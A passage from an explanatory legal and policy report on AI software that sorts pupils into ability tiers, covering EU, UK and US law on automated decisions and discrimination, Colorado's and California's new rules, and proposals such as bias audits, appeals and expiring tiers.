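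She might have good reasons for changing her mind in all 17 cases. To show this, a school would need her to record them, with evidence that she looked at something besides the tier, such as the pupil's recent work. Teachers in the Greek marking experiment only partly corrected mistaken marks on average, so a signature is poor evidence of an independent decision.

The decision also has to be significant. Moving a student to another table for a fortnight would not qualify, but placing them in a group that cannot take the exam needed for university probably would. If the placement is significant and the teacher merely approves the software's choice, a state school would most likely need a national law that authorises the automated decision. Consent is a weak alternative, because families may not feel free to refuse.

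A further ruling, in February 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. A parent could use the ruling to ask which facts put her son in the bottom tier and whether different facts would have moved him out of it. Trade secrets are not automatic grounds for refusing such a request, since a court or regulator can weigh them against the family's rights.

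### The UK after its 2025 data law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A school may now let software make a significant decision alone if the school tells the pupil about the decision and lets her respond, contest it and have a person intervene. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. A product that used data about a pupil's disability would face tighter limits than one that used only marks and attendance.

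The Act defines an automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The involvement of the teacher who gives way to the software in 17 of 20 disagreements might not count as meaningful. In that case the school could still use the software, but would have to provide the safeguards to families.

Group placement can easily be significant in England. A 14-year-old's maths group often determines which of the two GCSE maths papers she will take, and pupils who take the easier paper cannot get more than a grade 5 out of 9.

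The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its Equality Act 2010 forbids schools from using practices that put one ethnic group, for example, at a particular disadvantage, unless the school can justify them. State schools must also consider equality when they make decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to check it for racial or sex bias. The court did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. A state school that buys tiering software and relies only on the vendor's assurances could face the same criticism.

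### American civil-rights law

American law treats a product that uses race very differently from one that only has unequal effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in any school that takes federal money, and the Constitution limits public schools' use of race even more directly. In 2007 the Supreme Court struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that used individual pupils' race to assign them to schools. A public school would find it very hard to defend the imagined product if race were one of its inputs.

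Some fairness corrections have the same problem. A district that gave Black and white pupils different cut-offs to equalise their error rates would be treating individual pupils differently because of race, even if it meant to help. Measuring errors by race and then improving the model for everyone is much safer.

Courts ruled on the unequal effects of sorting students before schools used AI. In 1967 a federal judge abolished the tracks in Washington, D.C.'s public schools, partly because the tests used to sort children reflected their background more than their ability. But in 1985 a federal appeals court allowed Georgia districts to group pupils by achievement because the districts had shown an educational reason for it, even though Black pupils were overrepresented in the lower groups.

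Since 2001, families have been unable to sue under Title VI over unequal effects alone and have had to prove intent to discriminate. Federal agencies could still act on unequal effects under their own rules, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop giving priority to enforcing those rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own. That repeal did not remove the Department of Education's separate rule, but a family whose only evidence is that the software raises twice as many false alarms for Black pupils can expect little help from the federal government.

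The Department of Education also tried to limit what schools could do about racial gaps. In a February 2025 letter, it warned them against using other facts as stand-ins for race to change the racial balance. A federal judge struck down the letter that August, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026. In July 2025, the department told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI for purposes such as tutoring and advising if they followed existing law.

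Title IX still prohibits sex discrimination, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act still prohibits disability discrimination. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act forbids schools to choose a disabled child's programme using only one measure, so a school could not base the choice on the tier alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) warns that AI used in discipline, eligibility decisions and monitoring could breach these laws, particularly if it was trained on biased records.

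### State laws on automated decisions

Colorado has the broadest state law that covers education. The original 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI to assess the AI's effects every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, signed in May 2026, drops both requirements and relies on disclosure instead, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

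The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that "materially influences" a decision about access to an "education opportunity". It does not cover "classroom personalization" or routine student support unless they affect such access. The act would probably not apply to the imagined product if it only chose which exercises a pupil did next, but it probably would if pupils in the bottom group could not take advanced maths later.

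A school that used the product for such a decision would have to give notice beforehand, but a prominent public notice would be enough. If the decision went against a pupil, the school would have 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the software's role. FERPA requires no such notice. The family could then correct factual errors and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for a review by a trained person who does not simply accept the software's output. Schools may use their existing FERPA procedures for all this if they offer a reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration. As under FERPA, a family could not demand correction of the score itself.

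The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January that will determine how the act treats the teacher who nearly always follows the tier. A draft of 6 October would presume that the software influenced a decision whenever the person deciding had reviewed the software's output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses agreement with influence. The objection is right about the 80 placements that the teacher had reached on her own, which the presumption would cover. But the draft also lets an organisation rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, and her original list would be good evidence.

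The Colorado Department of Law's earlier draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), shows what a serious review might involve. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the decision or that person's junior. The reviewer also could not use automated decision software and would have to answer within 45 days. That is a long time in a school year of about nine months, so the draft also called for schools to suspend the decision in the meantime where possible. The department has since revised the draft, and consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules.

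Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and offenders usually get 60 days to fix the violation first. A lawsuit may delay enforcement past January. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act, and the US Justice Department joined the case, its first attempt to overturn a state AI law under a December 2025 presidential order (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026)). In April 2026 a judge paused enforcement until the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The pause appears to cover the new act too, because xAI's deadline for making that request is 28 days after the state adopts final rules for the original act "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it (quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*).

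California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day but will affect few schools. They cover education, but they bind only businesses that meet thresholds such as annual revenue of about $28 million, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). This leaves out public schools. The rules also apply only when software replaces human judgement. A private school chain could avoid them if its teachers understood the software's tier, considered it alongside other information and had the authority to overrule it. If teachers approved the tier without reviewing it, pupils would generally have a right either to opt out or to appeal to a person.

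Other states take narrower approaches. Texas bans building or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal effects alone do not prove intent. Knox (2026) reports in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* that Oklahoma does not let an AI tool be the primary basis for a grade or for deciding whether a pupil moves up a year. Taken literally, that rule would not cover a choice between two maths groups in the same year.

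More laws may follow. Legislators in 31 states considered 134 bills on AI in education in 2026 (Prokop, 2026, *NM lawmakers receive push to update AI education policies*).

### Proposals that are not yet law

Knox, a former official at the US Department of Education, wants districts to test AI tools for bias before buying them, as part of the privacy checks most already run. An evaluator would submit pieces of work that differ only in the pupil's name and signs of background, then compare the tool's responses. A tool that failed could not get a contract.

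This test would work well for language models that give feedback on essays. It would reveal little about the imagined product, which is not given names and could pass while raising far more false alarms for one group. For tiering software, the district would need a fairness audit based on past students' records.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states set rules for buying AI, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, monitor how the systems perform after purchase and give districts technical help. This would answer part of the objection about cost, since one state team could examine a product once for all 89 of New Mexico's districts. Each district would still need to check the product on its own pupils.

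Contracts could let schools test the model directly by submitting altered records, for example with only the postcode changed, and seeing how the tier changes. This would be more useful than a general right to audit. The contract could also require the vendor to give notice before replacing the model and to hand over old scores in a usable form. Vendors reasonably worry that competitors could copy a model by sending it thousands of records, but a contract can limit the number of queries and who makes them. Small districts have little power to demand such terms, so they would do better to negotiate jointly or through the state.

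Notice and appeal would help families most where a tier restricts what a pupil can study. If 2% of 5,000 pupils appealed each year and each review took two hours, a district would need 200 staff hours a year. That seems reasonable for decisions about courses. Reviewing weekly changes in reading level would waste staff time, because the next test could correct a mistake before anyone read the appeal.

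An expiry date for tiers would cost less and would stop outdated labels from following pupils. The software could delete each tier from teachers' screens after, say, one term unless new data supported it. Pupils might then lose the help that came with the tier, even if it was working, but a school could avoid this by reviewing the support separately.

Banning demographic features from sorting software would probably do little to equalize error rates across groups, though it would stop the software from counting a pupil's race against her. US law already makes it risky for public schools to use race, so a new ban would matter more for features such as family income. Any ban should still let auditors use demographic data.

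The main objection to all these rules is that students may go without help while the software is being checked. In the example of a college with 1,000 new students, the software flagged 70 of the 100 who were going to fail. If help enabled one in eight of those 70 to pass, a year's delay for testing would mean about nine fewer students passed. That loss would fall to two or three if staff could meanwhile use a simpler list, based on absences and failed courses, that found 50 of the 100. If the help did not work, students would lose nothing from the delay.

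Casap, who spent 15 years at Google promoting classroom technology, argues that fear of AI is leading policymakers to impose bans without considering such losses. In September 2026, New York City suspended generative AI use for a year for pupils up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles removed it from pupils' school devices. Neither policy covers reading screeners or tiering software, but he expects other places to copy the reasoning. He also points out that before software, teachers quietly sorted children like him based on impressions they didn't record.

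There are good reasons not to limit these rules to software. If a district requires notice and an appeal when software recommends the bottom maths group, but not when a teacher chooses it unaided, schools could avoid the rule by dropping the software and keeping the groups. A pupil who cannot take advanced maths also has the same reason to ask for a review whether or not software was involved.
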